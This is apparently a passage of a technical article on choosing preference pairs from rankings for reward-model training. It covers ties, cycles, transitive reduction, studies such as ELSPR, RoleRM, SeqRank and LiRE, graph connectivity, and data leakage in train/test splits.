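This matters for Bao and colleagues' data because ties are hard to avoid when someone rates five items on a nine-point scale. If all nine ratings were equally likely and the five were independent, the chance that all five would differ is

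(9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / 9⁵ ≈ 0.26,

so about three in four sets would contain a tie. An average set would have 8.9 strict pairs, of which the minimal set would need 4.5. The shortcut would keep 3.0, or a third fewer than necessary. Bao and colleagues found that the ratings were in fact roughly normally distributed, which makes ties more frequent because ratings cluster around the middle. With an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, for example, 82% of sets would contain at least one.

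They excluded tied pairs from training because this raised accuracy. When a scientist gave two hypotheses the same rating, this would have left three or fewer of the four consecutive pairs, and some of the scientist's expressed preferences could have been lost.

A developer could instead treat a tie as a label. If responses A, B, C and D are rated 8, 6, 6 and 3, the labels A–B, B = C and C–D are then enough, since anything better than B is also better than C. But this assumes that equal ratings mean equal quality. The scale may have been too coarse to separate B from C, and a direct comparison could still favour one of them.

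### Responses that nobody compared

People who judge pairs directly rarely judge all of them, and the result is often a partial order, in which some responses have no path between them in either direction. The same procedure works for partial orders. If A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D, it removes A–D and keeps the other four pairs, whether B and C were tied or nobody compared them.

A tie and a missing comparison give the same arrows, but a tie is evidence that two responses are similar in quality, while a missing comparison provides no evidence. A developer who wants to use ties later therefore has to store them separately. A program also shouldn't fill in a missing comparison from the order in which the responses are listed.

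### Cycles

Suppose someone judges all ten pairs of A to E separately and agrees with the ranking except that they choose E over A. This puts all five responses in one cycle, so the procedure would mark all ten pairs as inferable and delete the whole dataset. A more cautious version, which deletes an arrow only if another path leads from its start to its end, would keep only D–E, E–A and A–B. C would no longer appear in the data, and the remaining pairs would imply that D is better than B, although the person chose B over D.

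The mathematical definition still applies to graphs with cycles, but it helps little here. Weisstein notes that the reduction then need not be unique and may contain arrows that the original graph lacks. For these five responses, any ring through all of them has a path wherever the original graph does and uses the fewest arrows possible. One such ring includes an arrow from C to B, the opposite of what the person chose. Aho, Garey and Ullman select one standard representative for such graphs, which gives a single answer but doesn't show which judgement was wrong.

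The program therefore has to resolve cycles before it looks for inferable pairs. With so few responses, it can try every possible ranking and choose the one that contradicts the fewest judgements. Even nine responses have only 362,880 rankings. In the example, the best ranking is A, B, C, D, E, which contradicts only the choice of E over A. Dropping that judgement leaves nine consistent pairs, and the minimal set contains four of them.

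A cycle of three responses has no such solution. If A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, dropping any one label makes the other two consistent, but each choice gives a different ranking. Unless the rater can judge the pairs again, there is no good reason to drop one label rather than another. It is safer to leave all three pairs out of the reduction and either discard them or keep them as evidence that the responses are close.

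Another approach is to rank responses by how often they win. In *Aligning with Logic*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) score each response by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of comparisons it took part in. They tried this on human comparisons of summaries. At first, 98.4% of samples of five summaries had no cycles, but the annotators had made only about six comparisons per text, so cycles had little chance to appear. The researchers then flipped a tenth of the labels at random, which lowered the share without cycles to 87.6%, and used the scores to rebuild consistent rankings.

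They next added the comparisons that the rankings implied, which is the reverse of finding a minimal set. This took the data from 14,800 pairs to 30,900 and left out only pairs whose order was unknown. A language model that compares summaries agreed with human judgements 70.1% of the time after training on the enlarged data and 70.3% after training on the smaller, noisy data. Its judgements were more consistent with the enlarged data, with 95.4% of five-summary samples free of cycles instead of 91.9%. Because the data was cleaned and enlarged together, it is unclear from these results what the inferable pairs contributed.

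When several AI evaluators have judged the same responses, a program can also merge their preference graphs and then remove noise until no cycles remain, using the method in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*.

### ELSPR

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, studied cycles in the judgements of AI evaluators, which are language models that read two responses and choose the better one. Unlike a reward model, an evaluator does not give each response a single score, so its preferences can form cycles. Developers often use a strong evaluator's judgements to train a smaller one, which may then learn the same cycles.

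The researchers collected responses from 14 language models to each question in AlpacaEval, a public benchmark, which gives 91 pairs of responses per question. Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, judged each pair twice, once in each order. If the verdict changed with the order, the researchers recorded a tie, drawn as arrows in both directions between the two responses.

Cycles were found by looking for strongly connected components, the largest groups of responses in which every member can be reached from every other. A component counted as non-transitive if it had at least three members and they were not all tied with one another. The non-transitivity ratio is the share of all responses that belong to such components. For Qwen2.5-Max, it ranged from 64% to 75% across the benchmark's five datasets.

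These figures make the problem look worse than it is, because the ratio counts responses, not judgements, and a single mistaken verdict can raise it sharply. In the five-response example, reversing one judgement out of ten gives a ratio of 100%. Counting ties as links in a cycle raises the ratio further. Suppose A beats C in both orders, but the verdicts on A against B and on B against C change with the order, so both count as ties. The ties provide a path from C back to A, so all three responses count as non-transitive, although there is no cycle of strict preferences. B may lie between A and C, too close to either for the evaluator to tell them apart.

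To resolve each component, ELSPR ranks its members by number of wins, treats equal numbers as ties, and discards every original judgement that disagrees with this ranking. In the example, A and B have three wins each, C has two, and D and E have one each, so A ties with B and D ties with E. ELSPR therefore discards the mistaken choice of E over A, but also the correct judgements between A and B and between D and E. It keeps seven pairs, while the ranking with the fewest contradictions keeps nine.

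In the experiment, this process kept about 80% of the judgements. Yu and colleagues trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as evaluators on the raw and the cleaned data and tested them on all five datasets. The average non-transitivity ratio was 64.3% with the raw data and 50.5% with the cleaned data. This improvement depended on which judgements were removed. When each evaluator was tested on the dataset it had been trained on, the ratio averaged 59.9% with the raw data, 60.1% after a random fifth of the data was removed, and 46.7% with the cleaned data. Agreement with human preferences hardly changed, rising from 66.5% to 67.1%.

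Three annotators also judged 500 pairs from the cleaned data and 500 from the discarded data. They all agreed on 52.6% of the cleaned pairs but only 34.4% of the discarded ones. Qwen2.5-Max's judgements matched the annotators' majority on 80.6% of the cleaned pairs and 51.2% of the discarded ones. The discarded judgements were clearly worse on average, but about half matched the human majority, so the method also removes many sound judgements.

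In all five datasets, the texts in non-transitive pairs were also more similar to each other than those in transitive pairs. Yu and colleagues suggest that cycles arise when the difference in quality is too small for the evaluator to notice. If so, cleaning will tend to remove the pairs closest in quality, which a minimal set depends on. If A–B is missing, for example, it can't be inferred from A–C and B–C. A developer who wants both a consistent dataset and a complete ranking may therefore need new judgements of the closest pairs.

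This kind of cleaning removes contradictions but not redundancy. In the example, the seven pairs that ELSPR keeps still include A–D, B–D and B–E, which can all be inferred from pairs involving C. Running the reduction afterwards removes these three and leaves A–C, B–C, C–D and C–E.

### Pairs that should stay

The reduction identifies logically redundant pairs. Redundancy is a good reason to delete derived pairs but not separately judged ones, so a dataset should record where each label came from.

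Repeated judgements of a single pair should stay as well. Suppose a person compares A with B on ten occasions and chooses A eight times. For the reduction, the program has to turn these judgements into one arrow from A to B, and the two dissenting choices disappear. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 80% corresponds to a score difference of

ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39,

and training on all ten judgements pulls the difference towards that value. A single label in A's favour has no such limit, and training on it keeps pushing the scores apart. It is better to use the arrows only to find out which derived pairs to delete, and to leave the separate judgements in the training data.

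Some labels also record how strongly a person prefers one response over another. An annotator might mark A as slightly better than B, B as slightly better than C, and A as much better than C. The first two labels imply the direction of the third but not its strength, because two slight preferences could add up to a moderate or strong one. Anyone training with a loss that uses preference strength should keep all three.

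A program can, however, restore score gaps calculated from ratings by adding up the adjacent gaps. The gaps also let it restore ties. If A, B, C and D are rated 8, 6, 6 and 3, the minimal set records a gap of 2 for both A–B and A–C, so B and C must have had the same rating.

However, the program must store the gaps, because the directions alone do not determine them. Ratings of 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2 give the same four adjacent pairs as ratings of 9, 8, 3, 2 and 1, but B is rated 1 point above C in the first case and 5 points above in the second.

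## Does dropping the inferable pairs give a better reward model?

Bao and colleagues' result suggests that developers should train on the minimal set, but a similar experiment with chatbot responses suggests otherwise. In *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, Ding, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a reward model for role play, in which a chatbot speaks as a character with a given personality and history. They tried three sets of pairs from the same human rankings, and the minimal set, which contained only adjacent pairs, gave the worst results.

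### RoleRM

Ding and colleagues collected rankings for about 35,000 conversations. In each, trained annotators ranked five candidate responses to the same message, picking the best and the worst first and then ordering the rest. The researchers then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model from Meta, on each of the three sets of pairs, using the plain Bradley–Terry loss and the same hyperparameters, including batches of 256 pairs.

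| Training set | Pairs from a ranking A to E | Total pairs | Updates per epoch | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | 140,000 | about 550 | no reliable convergence |
| Best/worst | every pair that includes A or E | 220,000 | about 860 | early gain, then oscillation |
| Full | all ten | 290,000 | about 1,130 | rise for two epochs, mild decline in the third |

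Ding and colleagues attribute the model's disagreement with annotators on distant pairs to weak and inconsistent gradients from closely matched responses. The gradients were probably inconsistent, but the claim that they were weak is less plausible, because the Bradley–Terry loss produces its largest gradients on pairs that the model has not yet separated. A model that orders every adjacent pair correctly also orders the distant pairs correctly, so this model must have misordered some adjacent pairs too.

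Unreliable labels are a likely cause of the adjacent pairs' failure. Ding and colleagues report that even experienced annotators found it hard to rank all five responses. Most mistakes were probably swaps between neighbouring responses, which spoil a larger share of the adjacent pairs than of the full set. When they filtered out uncertain samples by majority vote and a second check, training became more stable on both the best/worst set and the full set. They did not train on a cleaned adjacent set, so it is unclear whether adjacent pairs fail in general or only when their labels are this noisy.

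The runs also differed in length. With equal batch sizes, the full set gave about twice as many updates per epoch, so two epochs on the adjacent pairs gave about as many updates as one on the full set. This probably put the adjacent pairs at a disadvantage, but it doesn't easily explain why training on them failed to converge, since the model trained on the full set was already improving steadily during its first epoch.

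The model trained on the full set got worse in the third epoch, which looks like the overfitting that OpenAI had seen. On average, each response appeared 3.3 times per epoch in the full set, twice as often as in the adjacent set, so it had appeared between six and seven times before the decline began. Repetition may well have harmed the model, but only after it had overtaken the one trained on adjacent pairs.

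The best/worst set helps to separate redundancy from other causes. Only one of its seven pairs, A–E, can be inferred from the others. It lacks B–C and C–D, so it doesn't determine the order of B, C and D. If redundancy mattered most, this set should have performed much like the adjacent one, but it did better. Its advantage must come from something else, perhaps more reliable labels, wider gaps or the additional updates.

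Ding and colleagues' study, like Bao and colleagues', had one person judge five texts. But Bao and colleagues' scientists rated hypotheses on three separate criteria, whereas Ding and colleagues' annotators gave one overall ranking. Only Bao and colleagues' loss had a margin, which can keep pushing the scores of distant pairs apart. Inferable pairs could therefore do more harm in one study than in the other.

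The finished RoleRM model scored 88.3% on the researchers' own benchmark, against 70.6% for the best open model they tested. This is weak evidence that the choice of pairs helped, because they trained the finished model on cleaned data mixed with several public datasets.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues asked what determines how quickly a reward model learns from pairs, and their theory suggests why distant pairs might help. A pair's true margin is the difference between the two responses' true scores. The model orders the pair correctly if its error on that difference is smaller than the margin. If the ratings of 9, 7, 6, 4 and 2 in the running example are the true scores, the model can misjudge the difference between A and E by almost 7 points without reversing them, but the difference between B and C by less than 1 point.

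The typical size of the error depends on what Pukdee and colleagues call connectivity, written λ. For any two scoring functions the model could learn, they divide the average squared disagreement between the two on the training pairs by the variance of their disagreement across all responses. Connectivity is the lowest value this ratio can take. When λ is low, a model can be badly wrong about the responses as a whole and still be almost right on the training pairs.

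The average squared error is at most C/λ, where C is larger for more flexible models and shrinks as the number of samples grows. It follows that the error can exceed k on no more than C/(k²λ) of the test pairs, because a larger share would by itself push the average above C/λ. This gives a guarantee on accuracy:

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a true margin of at least k) − C/(k²λ)

for any positive k. In the example, nine of the ten pairs have a margin of at least 2. If the average squared error is 1, the guarantee with k = 2 is 0.9 − 0.25, or 65%.

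### The five responses as a graph

If every response has its own freely adjustable score, connectivity is equivalent to a standard quantity in graph theory, the Fiedler value. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that lists how many pairs each response belongs to on the diagonal and has −1 wherever two responses form a pair. For the adjacent pairs, the matrix is:

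```
      A    B    C    D    E
A     1   −1    0    0    0
B    −1    2   −1    0    0
C     0   −1    2   −1    0
D     0    0   −1    2   −1
E     0    0    0   −1    1
```

For the full set, every diagonal entry is 4 and every other entry is −1. The smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because adding the same number to all five scores changes no difference. The second-smallest is the lowest possible value of

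(sum of (e_i − e_j)² over the pairs) / (sum of e_i² over the responses),

where the e's are errors in the five scores that add up to zero.

Suppose the errors from A to E are +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2. Their squares add up to 10. The four adjacent pairs each differ by 1, so their squared differences add up to 4 and the ratio of the two sums is 4/10 = 0.4, close to the lowest possible value of 0.38. The full set also includes three differences of 2, two of 3 and one of 4. Its squared differences add up to 4 + 12 + 18 + 16 = 50, and the ratio is 5. An error that changes gradually along the ranking is much easier to detect by comparing A with E than by comparing neighbours.

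| Set of pairs | Number of pairs | Fiedler value | Fiedler value per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent | 4 | 0.38 | 0.095 |
| Best response against each of the others | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Best/worst, as in RoleRM | 7 | 2 | 0.29 |
| Full | 10 | 5 | 0.5 |

Connectivity per pair is the fairer comparison, because Pukdee and colleagues average over pairs. By this measure, the full set has 5.2 times the connectivity of the adjacent pairs. With the same number of independent samples, an average squared error of 1 would fall to about 0.19 and the guarantee would rise from 65% to 85%. For nine responses, the ratio is almost 17.

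Neither four-pair set contains an inferable pair, but the set that pairs the best response with each of the others has 2.6 times the connectivity of the chain. So the chain's weakness comes from its shape, which puts four steps between A and E. The chain does give the order of B, C, D and E, which the other set doesn't, and connectivity doesn't measure that advantage.

A chain of five isolated scores also exaggerates the problem for a real reward model, which uses the same parameters for every text, so what it learns about clarity from one prompt affects its scores on all the others. For a model that adds up weighted features, connectivity depends on how much the features differ between the two responses in a pair, across the whole dataset. Thousands of adjacent pairs from different prompts can cover many kinds of difference, but adjacent responses will often be similar. If clarity falls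 by one unit with each place in the ranking, the average squared difference is 1 among the adjacent pairs and 5 in the full set.

### Tests of the theory

Pukdee and colleagues first tested their theory on artificial data, where they knew the true scores. They generated 16 items and trained a small neural network on comparisons between them. Spacing the true scores evenly, without changing their order, raised accuracy substantially when there were few training pairs. The improvement was largest on the test pairs with the smallest margins.

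Another experiment varied the rejected responses from very easy to very hard. Both extremes lowered connectivity, and low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy. This is expected, because λ describes the worst error a model could make, and a particular model may not make it. Raising connectivity also didn't help when the margins were too small to learn from.

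They also trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested all of them on UltraFeedback, with test labels from a strong existing reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

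SHP did better than the two datasets above it despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF has a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and did no worse. The datasets also differ in subject matter, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of matching the test. These results support connectivity as a rough diagnostic for a whole dataset, but they don't test whether a developer should keep four pairs or ten from the same ranking.

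### Why derived pairs break the argument

The guarantee holds for independent samples, but pairs derived from one ranking are not independent. This matters a great deal when comparing the chain with the full set.

Suppose first that a person estimates each gap separately, with an independent error of variance v. Finding the gap between A and E from the adjacent pairs requires adding four estimates, so the variance is 4v. With separate estimates for all ten pairs, the best combined estimate has a variance of 0.4v. Making two and a half times as many judgements therefore reduces the variance tenfold, a benefit that connectivity describes well.

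Now suppose a program derives the gaps from ratings, and the person rated B at 8 when it deserved a 7. The gap between A and B is then one point too small, and the gap between B and C is one point too large. Adding them gives the correct gap of 3 between A and C, because the error in B's rating cancels. Likewise, the four adjacent gaps add up to the gap recorded for the derived pair A–E, so including that pair cannot improve the estimate.

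The full set's higher connectivity therefore adds evidence when pairs are judged separately, but little when their labels are derived. If the full set still gives a better model from derived labels, it must do so by changing how the model trains. For instance, it might put more weight on reliable labels or put all five responses in the right order from the first step. Both effects could have helped RoleRM, whose pairs all came from rankings.

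### One pair from each set of responses

Another way to avoid redundancy is to keep only one pair from each set of responses. This discards most of the ranking, but each response appears at most once. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) studied a common version of this method. A language model writes N responses to a prompt, a judge picks the best, and the program pairs it with either the worst response or a random other one.

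A larger N widens the margins that the reward model learns. The calculation is simplest if the rejected response is a fresh sample from the same language model. A response better than 90% of the model's output beats N − 1 rivals with probability 0.9^(N−1), and a median response with probability 0.5^(N−1). Among pairs that contain both of these responses, the odds that the better one is the winner are therefore 1.8^(N−1) to 1, which is a probability of 64% for N = 2, 85% for N = 4 and more than 99.9% for N = 16. The Bradley–Terry model translates higher probabilities into larger score differences.

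The margin grows in proportion to N, but connectivity falls and can do so exponentially. The winner is almost always an excellent response, so the data contains fewer comparisons between middling ones as N grows. With best-against-worst pairs, the graph shrinks towards a single link between the best and worst responses.

Which effect is larger depends on the amount of data. On artificial data, a large N gave higher accuracy when there were few pairs. From 8,192 pairs upwards, N = 2 did as well or better, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, a large N again helped when there were few pairs, and 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. As the data grew, a small N matched the accuracy of a large N but never exceeded it.

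The same experiment gives the clearest evidence that pairs with wide gaps train better. Best-against-worst pairs beat best-against-random pairs when data was scarce and did about equally well when it was plentiful. An existing reward model supplied the labels for both training and testing, so no label was wrong by that standard, and wide gaps must have helped for some reason besides fewer labelling mistakes. The advantage could be larger in human data, where close calls are less reliable.

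Pukdee and colleagues conclude that developers should use a large N when preference labels are expensive. The researchers estimate that finding the best of N responses in a knockout tournament takes about log₂ N comparisons, but that is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, so building 2,048 pairs with N = 16 would take 30,720 comparisons, while the equally accurate dataset with N = 2 takes 8,192. A large N saves human effort only if a person can pick the best response at a glance, as may be possible with images, or if a cheap automatic judge picks it.

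### SeqRank

Researchers in robot learning had been adding inferred pairs on purpose for several years before Bao and colleagues attributed overfitting to such pairs. In this field, people compare short clips of a robot's movements instead of texts. Human judgements are expensive, so researchers want to get several pairs from each one.

*Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee et al., 2023) introduced SeqRank, which has two versions. The sequential version compares each new clip with the previous one, and the root version compares it with the best clip so far. Both add every pair that follows by transitivity.

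Suppose five clips arrive in the order D, C, E, A, B, where A is the best and E the worst. In the root version, C beats D and then E. Next, A beats C, which implies that A also beats D and E, and finally A beats B. These four judgements produce six pairs. Over many random orders, the root version approaches 2 pairs per judgement and the sequential version 1.39.

Compared with independently chosen pairs, the root version raised average reward in five simulated locomotion tasks by 29.0% and the average success rate in six manipulation tasks by 25.0%, from 65.7% to 82.1%. The sequential version raised them by only 10.3% and 1.2%. Much of the root version's locomotion gain came from one task, in which a four-legged robot walks, and without it the gain would be about 13%. A simulated judge with access to the true reward made all the choices in these tests, so the preferences were perfectly consistent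 and no inferred preference could be wrong.

Five human participants also trained a simulated running robot from scratch with 200 judgements, and the average reward was 47.7% higher with the root version than with independent pairs. On a real robot arm, the reward model's accuracy was 84.9% with the root version, 80.9% with the sequential version and 75.8% with independent pairs.

The gains may not come from the inferred pairs, however. SeqRank changes both which clips people compare and how many pairs the model receives, and the main experiments have no run with the new comparisons but without the inferred pairs. The difference between the two versions suggests that the choice of comparisons matters. The root version compares many clips with a single good one, which links them more closely than a chain does. SeqRank also uses about half as many distinct clips, N + 1 for N judgements instead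 of 2N. This less varied training data should have hurt its performance, which makes the gains more impressive.

Hwang and colleagues also derived an error bound that allows for dependent pairs. It contains the factor

√((Δ + 1) / S),

where S is the number of pairs and Δ is the largest number of other pairs on which any one pair depends. As a rough illustration, suppose that pairs depend on each other only if they share a response. Among the adjacent pairs from A to E, B–C shares a response with two others, so the factor is √(3/4) = 0.87. In the full set, every pair shares a response with six others, and the factor is √(7/10) = 0.84. The two are almost equal because the additional dependence offsets nearly all the benefit of having more pairs. For nine responses, the adjacent pairs even come out slightly ahead, at 0.61 against 0.65. Once one allows for dependence, little remains of the fivefold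 advantage in connectivity.

### LiRE

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, went further than SeqRank with LiRE, a method that builds complete rankings from pairwise judgements by binary insertion. For example, to place C in the list A, B, D, E, a person could compare it with B and then with D. If C loses to B but beats D, it goes between them, and two judgements have produced four pairs that involve C. LiRE adds items this way until it has used 100 judgements, then starts a new list. It trains on all the pairs from every list.

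With 500 judgements, LiRE produces about 5,700 pairs, or about 11 per judgement, from only about 240 distinct clips, whereas independent comparisons produce 500 pairs from 1,000 clips. Despite using fewer clips, LiRE did better on most of the robot tasks.

Part of the gain came from a second change, in which LiRE replaces the usual Bradley–Terry probability with r_i/(r_i + r_j) and keeps all rewards positive. This stretches the differences between high rewards. Choi and colleagues tested each change separately, and the table gives success rates for three tasks with 500 judgements.

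| Task | Independent pairs, Bradley–Terry | Ranked lists, Bradley–Terry | Independent pairs, LiRE's formula | Ranked lists, LiRE's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a box | 10.3% | 22.7% | 11.3% | 51.5% |
| Turning a dial | 50.2% | 65.9% | 77.3% | 79.1% |
| Pulling a lever | 50.5% | 57.9% | 70.2% | 95.7% |

With the Bradley–Terry formula, the lists raised the success rate by 7 to 16 percentage points. These gains are the relevant ones for most reward models, and they are much smaller than the gains from both changes together. They are also uncertain, because results varied by about 10 points between runs.

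Longer lists generally did better. On the lever task, with LiRE's formula and 500 judgements in total, success rose from 70% with independent pairs to 93% with lists of 20 judgements each and 99% with a single list. This would be expected if inferred pairs help, but longer lists also change which clips people compare. Sorting a list requires a judgement on every adjacent pair, so the judgements behind a LiRE list already contain the minimal set. The main experiments don't include training on those judgements alone, which would have shown what the inferred pairs add.

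When Choi and colleagues randomly reversed up to 30% of the judgements, LiRE's performance fell less than that of independent pairs. On the lever task, LiRE with 30% noise did better than independent pairs with none. This is surprising, because a wrong judgement during insertion can put a clip in the wrong half of the list and give it many wrong labels. The other pairs in the list apparently made up for these errors.

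In a test with real judgements, one of the researchers supplied 200 labels for each method on a button-pressing task. With the Bradley–Terry formula, LiRE succeeded 78.3% of the time, SeqRank 40.9% and independent pairs 38.0%. One person who knows the project is probably more consistent than a group of annotators, so this test favours methods that rely on transitivity.

All these figures measure how well a robot performs, which is only indirect evidence of how accurately the reward model orders new pairs. On one task, robots trained with LiRE's rewards succeeded 79% of the time, compared with 56% for those trained with the true rewards, so a reward function can evidently be useful for training without being the most accurate one. These reward models also score a robot's movements, which contain no distinctive phrases to memorise, so they may be harmed less by repetition than a large language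 model is.

### GraphDPO

A more recent method keeps the inferable relations but avoids treating them as separate examples. It is a form of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's score depends on how much more probable it has become since training began, and the loss is the Bradley–Terry loss applied to those scores. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, argue that splitting a ranking into independent pairs adds redundant supervision and discards the structure of the ranking. Their alternative, GraphDPO, does not reduce the ranking to adjacent pairs. For each response i that beats at least one other, it uses the loss

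−s_i + log(sum of e^s over i and every response below it),

and averages these losses over the prompt. If A to D have ratings of 8, 6, 6 and 3, the loss for A compares it with B, C and D together, and those for B and C each compare one of them with D. The inferable relation between A and D remains, but only as part of A's comparison with everything below it. B and C never compete, because they are tied. For a ranking without ties, this is the Plackett–Luce loss, divided by a constant.

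The GraphDPO experiments used mathematics and programming problems, with eight attempts at each. Without any reference solutions in training, GraphDPO reached 92.4% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, compared with 87.1% for DPO. On the programming test APPS, GraphDPO reached 72.9% and DPO reached 68.4%.

These results provide little evidence about inferable pairs. The DPO model trained only on the best and worst of the eight attempts, so the comparison includes neither the full set nor the minimal set. In GSM8K, every answer is either right or wrong, and with only two levels of quality there are no inferable pairs. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement on GSM8K to how the loss groups responses and handles ties. APPS is more relevant because a program can pass some tests and fail others, but the untrained model's eight attempts fell into three or more levels of quality for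 only 17.8% of the problems.

### Where each choice of pairs has worked

Training on all the pairs has worked well when the training method limits repetition. RoleRM improved over two epochs on the full set, and OpenAI's reward models stopped overfitting once each prompt's pairs were in the same batch. A developer who already has rankings can therefore keep all the pairs, group them by prompt and stop when validation accuracy starts to fall. Pairs of responses ranked far apart call for more caution when the loss uses a large margin.

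The case for training only on adjacent pairs is strongest when a program derived every label from reliable ratings and the training code treats each pair as a separate example. Dropping the inferable pairs then removes repetition without losing any evidence about the ranking. Bao and colleagues used derived labels, and the minimal set reportedly avoided strong overfitting in their experiments. RoleRM gives a reason to avoid this approach when annotators can't reliably tell adjacent responses apart.

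Pairs of the best and worst responses suit small datasets, and raters usually find these extremes easiest to identify. Such pairs are less suitable when the reward model must choose among several good responses, because the training data contains few comparisons between good responses. RoleRM's best/worst set, which also compared the middle responses with both extremes, gave a quick gain but unstable training.

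Adding inferred pairs to actual judgements has worked in robot learning, where the judgements were mostly consistent and the alternative was to learn from a few hundred isolated comparisons. A large set of rated texts already gives the model plenty of pairs, so extra pairs that repeat the same ratings help less.

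## How should pairs from one ranking be divided between training and test data?

Developers usually make a test set by holding back a random fifth of the examples. But when the examples are pairs from rankings, the training pairs imply the labels of many test pairs, and a reward model can get those right by memorizing the training pairs. Keeping all the responses to a prompt on the same side of the split prevents this. Developers still have to decide which pairs from each test ranking to count.

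### How much a random split gives away

Suppose a program puts each of the ten pairs from A to E in the training set with probability 0.8 and in the test set otherwise. The label of an adjacent test pair such as B–C can never be inferred from the training pairs. If A–C is a test pair, its label can be inferred when A–B and B–C are both training pairs, which happens with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

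A–D can be inferred through B or C. Each chain is incomplete with probability 0.36, and the two share no pair, so at least one is complete with probability 1 − 0.36² = 0.870. A–E has three such chains, so the probability is 1 − 0.36³ = 0.953. Including longer chains raises both probabilities slightly.

| Rank distance of test pair | Number of pairs | Inferable in two steps | Inferable by any chain |
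|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.870 | 0.891 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.953 | 0.970 |

With two-step chains alone, the expected share of inferable test pairs is

(4 × 0 + 3 × 0.64 + 2 × 0.870 + 1 × 0.953) / 10 ≈ 46%.

Longer chains bring it to 47%. For rankings of nine responses it is about 68%.

A model that had memorised all its training pairs but learned nothing about what makes a response good would get these 47% right and could guess the rest. Its test accuracy would be about 0.47 + 0.53/2, or 73%, slightly higher than the best validation accuracy of Verhoeven and colleagues' models (72%).

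This leak narrows the accuracy gap, while redundant training pairs are said to widen it. In a dataset with both problems, a small gap may only mean that the two effects offset each other.

The leak is larger if the loss uses score gaps. Suppose the training data records that A is 2 points above B and 3 points above C. A loss with a margin trains the model to put a larger gap between A and C than between A and B, which reveals the order of B and C even though the training data doesn't pair them. Any chain of training pairs that connects two responses is then enough to reveal their order, regardless of which response is preferred in each pair, and about 98% of test pairs are connected by such a chain.

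Splitting the minimal set at random has the opposite effect. Suppose B–C is the test pair, and A–B and C–D are training pairs. Training lowers B's score, because B lost to A, and raises C's score, because C beat D. A model that has memorised these texts will therefore tend to rank C above B, which is wrong. The other adjacent pairs have the same problem. If A–B is the test pair, the model has never seen A but has seen B win.

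With a random split, memorisation therefore raises test scores on the full set and lowers them on the minimal set, so a comparison between the two will favour the full set. Bao and colleagues found that the minimal set did better, which this kind of leak cannot explain.

### A probe that scored below chance

Random splitting also caused the error in the first version of Jan Kirin's *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*. The study used probes, small classifiers applied to a language model's internal activations, to predict which of two replies a person had preferred.

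One probe labelled each reply separately as preferred or rejected. Kirin had split the replies at random, so most test replies had their partner in the training data. The two replies in a pair follow the same conversation but have opposite labels. The probe had learned to recognise particular conversations, so it tended to give a test reply its partner's label, which was always wrong. It scored 21.75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Kirin first took this as evidence that the language model represents preference only as a comparison between replies. With both replies in each pair on the same side of the split, the probe scored 54.9%.

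Another probe took as input the difference between the activations for the two replies. Each pair supplied two rows, the difference and its negative, with opposite labels. Random splitting put the negatives of training rows into the test set, and a probe of this type that classifies a row correctly also classifies its negative correctly. The probe scored 84.5% in the first version and 61.5% after correction.

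The same error made one result far too low and another far too high. The low score was harder to recognise as an error because it looked like a discovery. Kirin recommends dividing the data by the unit that generates the rows, then checking that no unit appears in both the training and test data.

### Shared items in biology

Biologists ran into this problem earlier, in programs that predict whether two proteins interact. Park and Marcotte (2012), in *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, sorted test pairs by whether the training data contained both proteins, one of them or neither. They tested seven prediction methods on yeast and human data. Accuracy differed significantly between the three groups, and the methods generally did much better on proteins they had been trained on.

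In the usual random splits, both proteins appeared in the training data for more than 99% of test pairs, but for only 19% of all possible pairs of human proteins. A good test result was therefore weak evidence of accuracy on most of the pairs a biologist might ask about. Park and Marcotte advise reporting accuracy separately for pairs with both, one or neither of their proteins in the training data.

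The mismatch is worse for reward models. In the random split of A to E, both responses in a test pair also appear in training pairs about 98% of the time. During reinforcement learning, almost every response is new, so the relevant test pairs are those with neither response in the training data.

*Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri, 2026) shows that a model can pass a leaky test after learning very little. Its simple baselines used only the share of each item's known pairings that were positive. Some used just one side of the pair, such as the target protein and not the drug, yet they performed about as well as advanced models. On test sets where each item had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative pairings, the baselines fell close to chance and the advanced models also did much worse.

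Reward model developers can run the same kind of check with a baseline that scores each response by the share of its training pairs that it won. Unseen responses score one half, and ties count as half correct. On a clean split, this baseline gets exactly 50%, because no test response appears in the training pairs and every test pair is therefore a tie. If developers hold back only A–C from the ten pairs, A has won all three of its remaining pairs and C two of three, so the baseline gets A–C right without using the text of either response.

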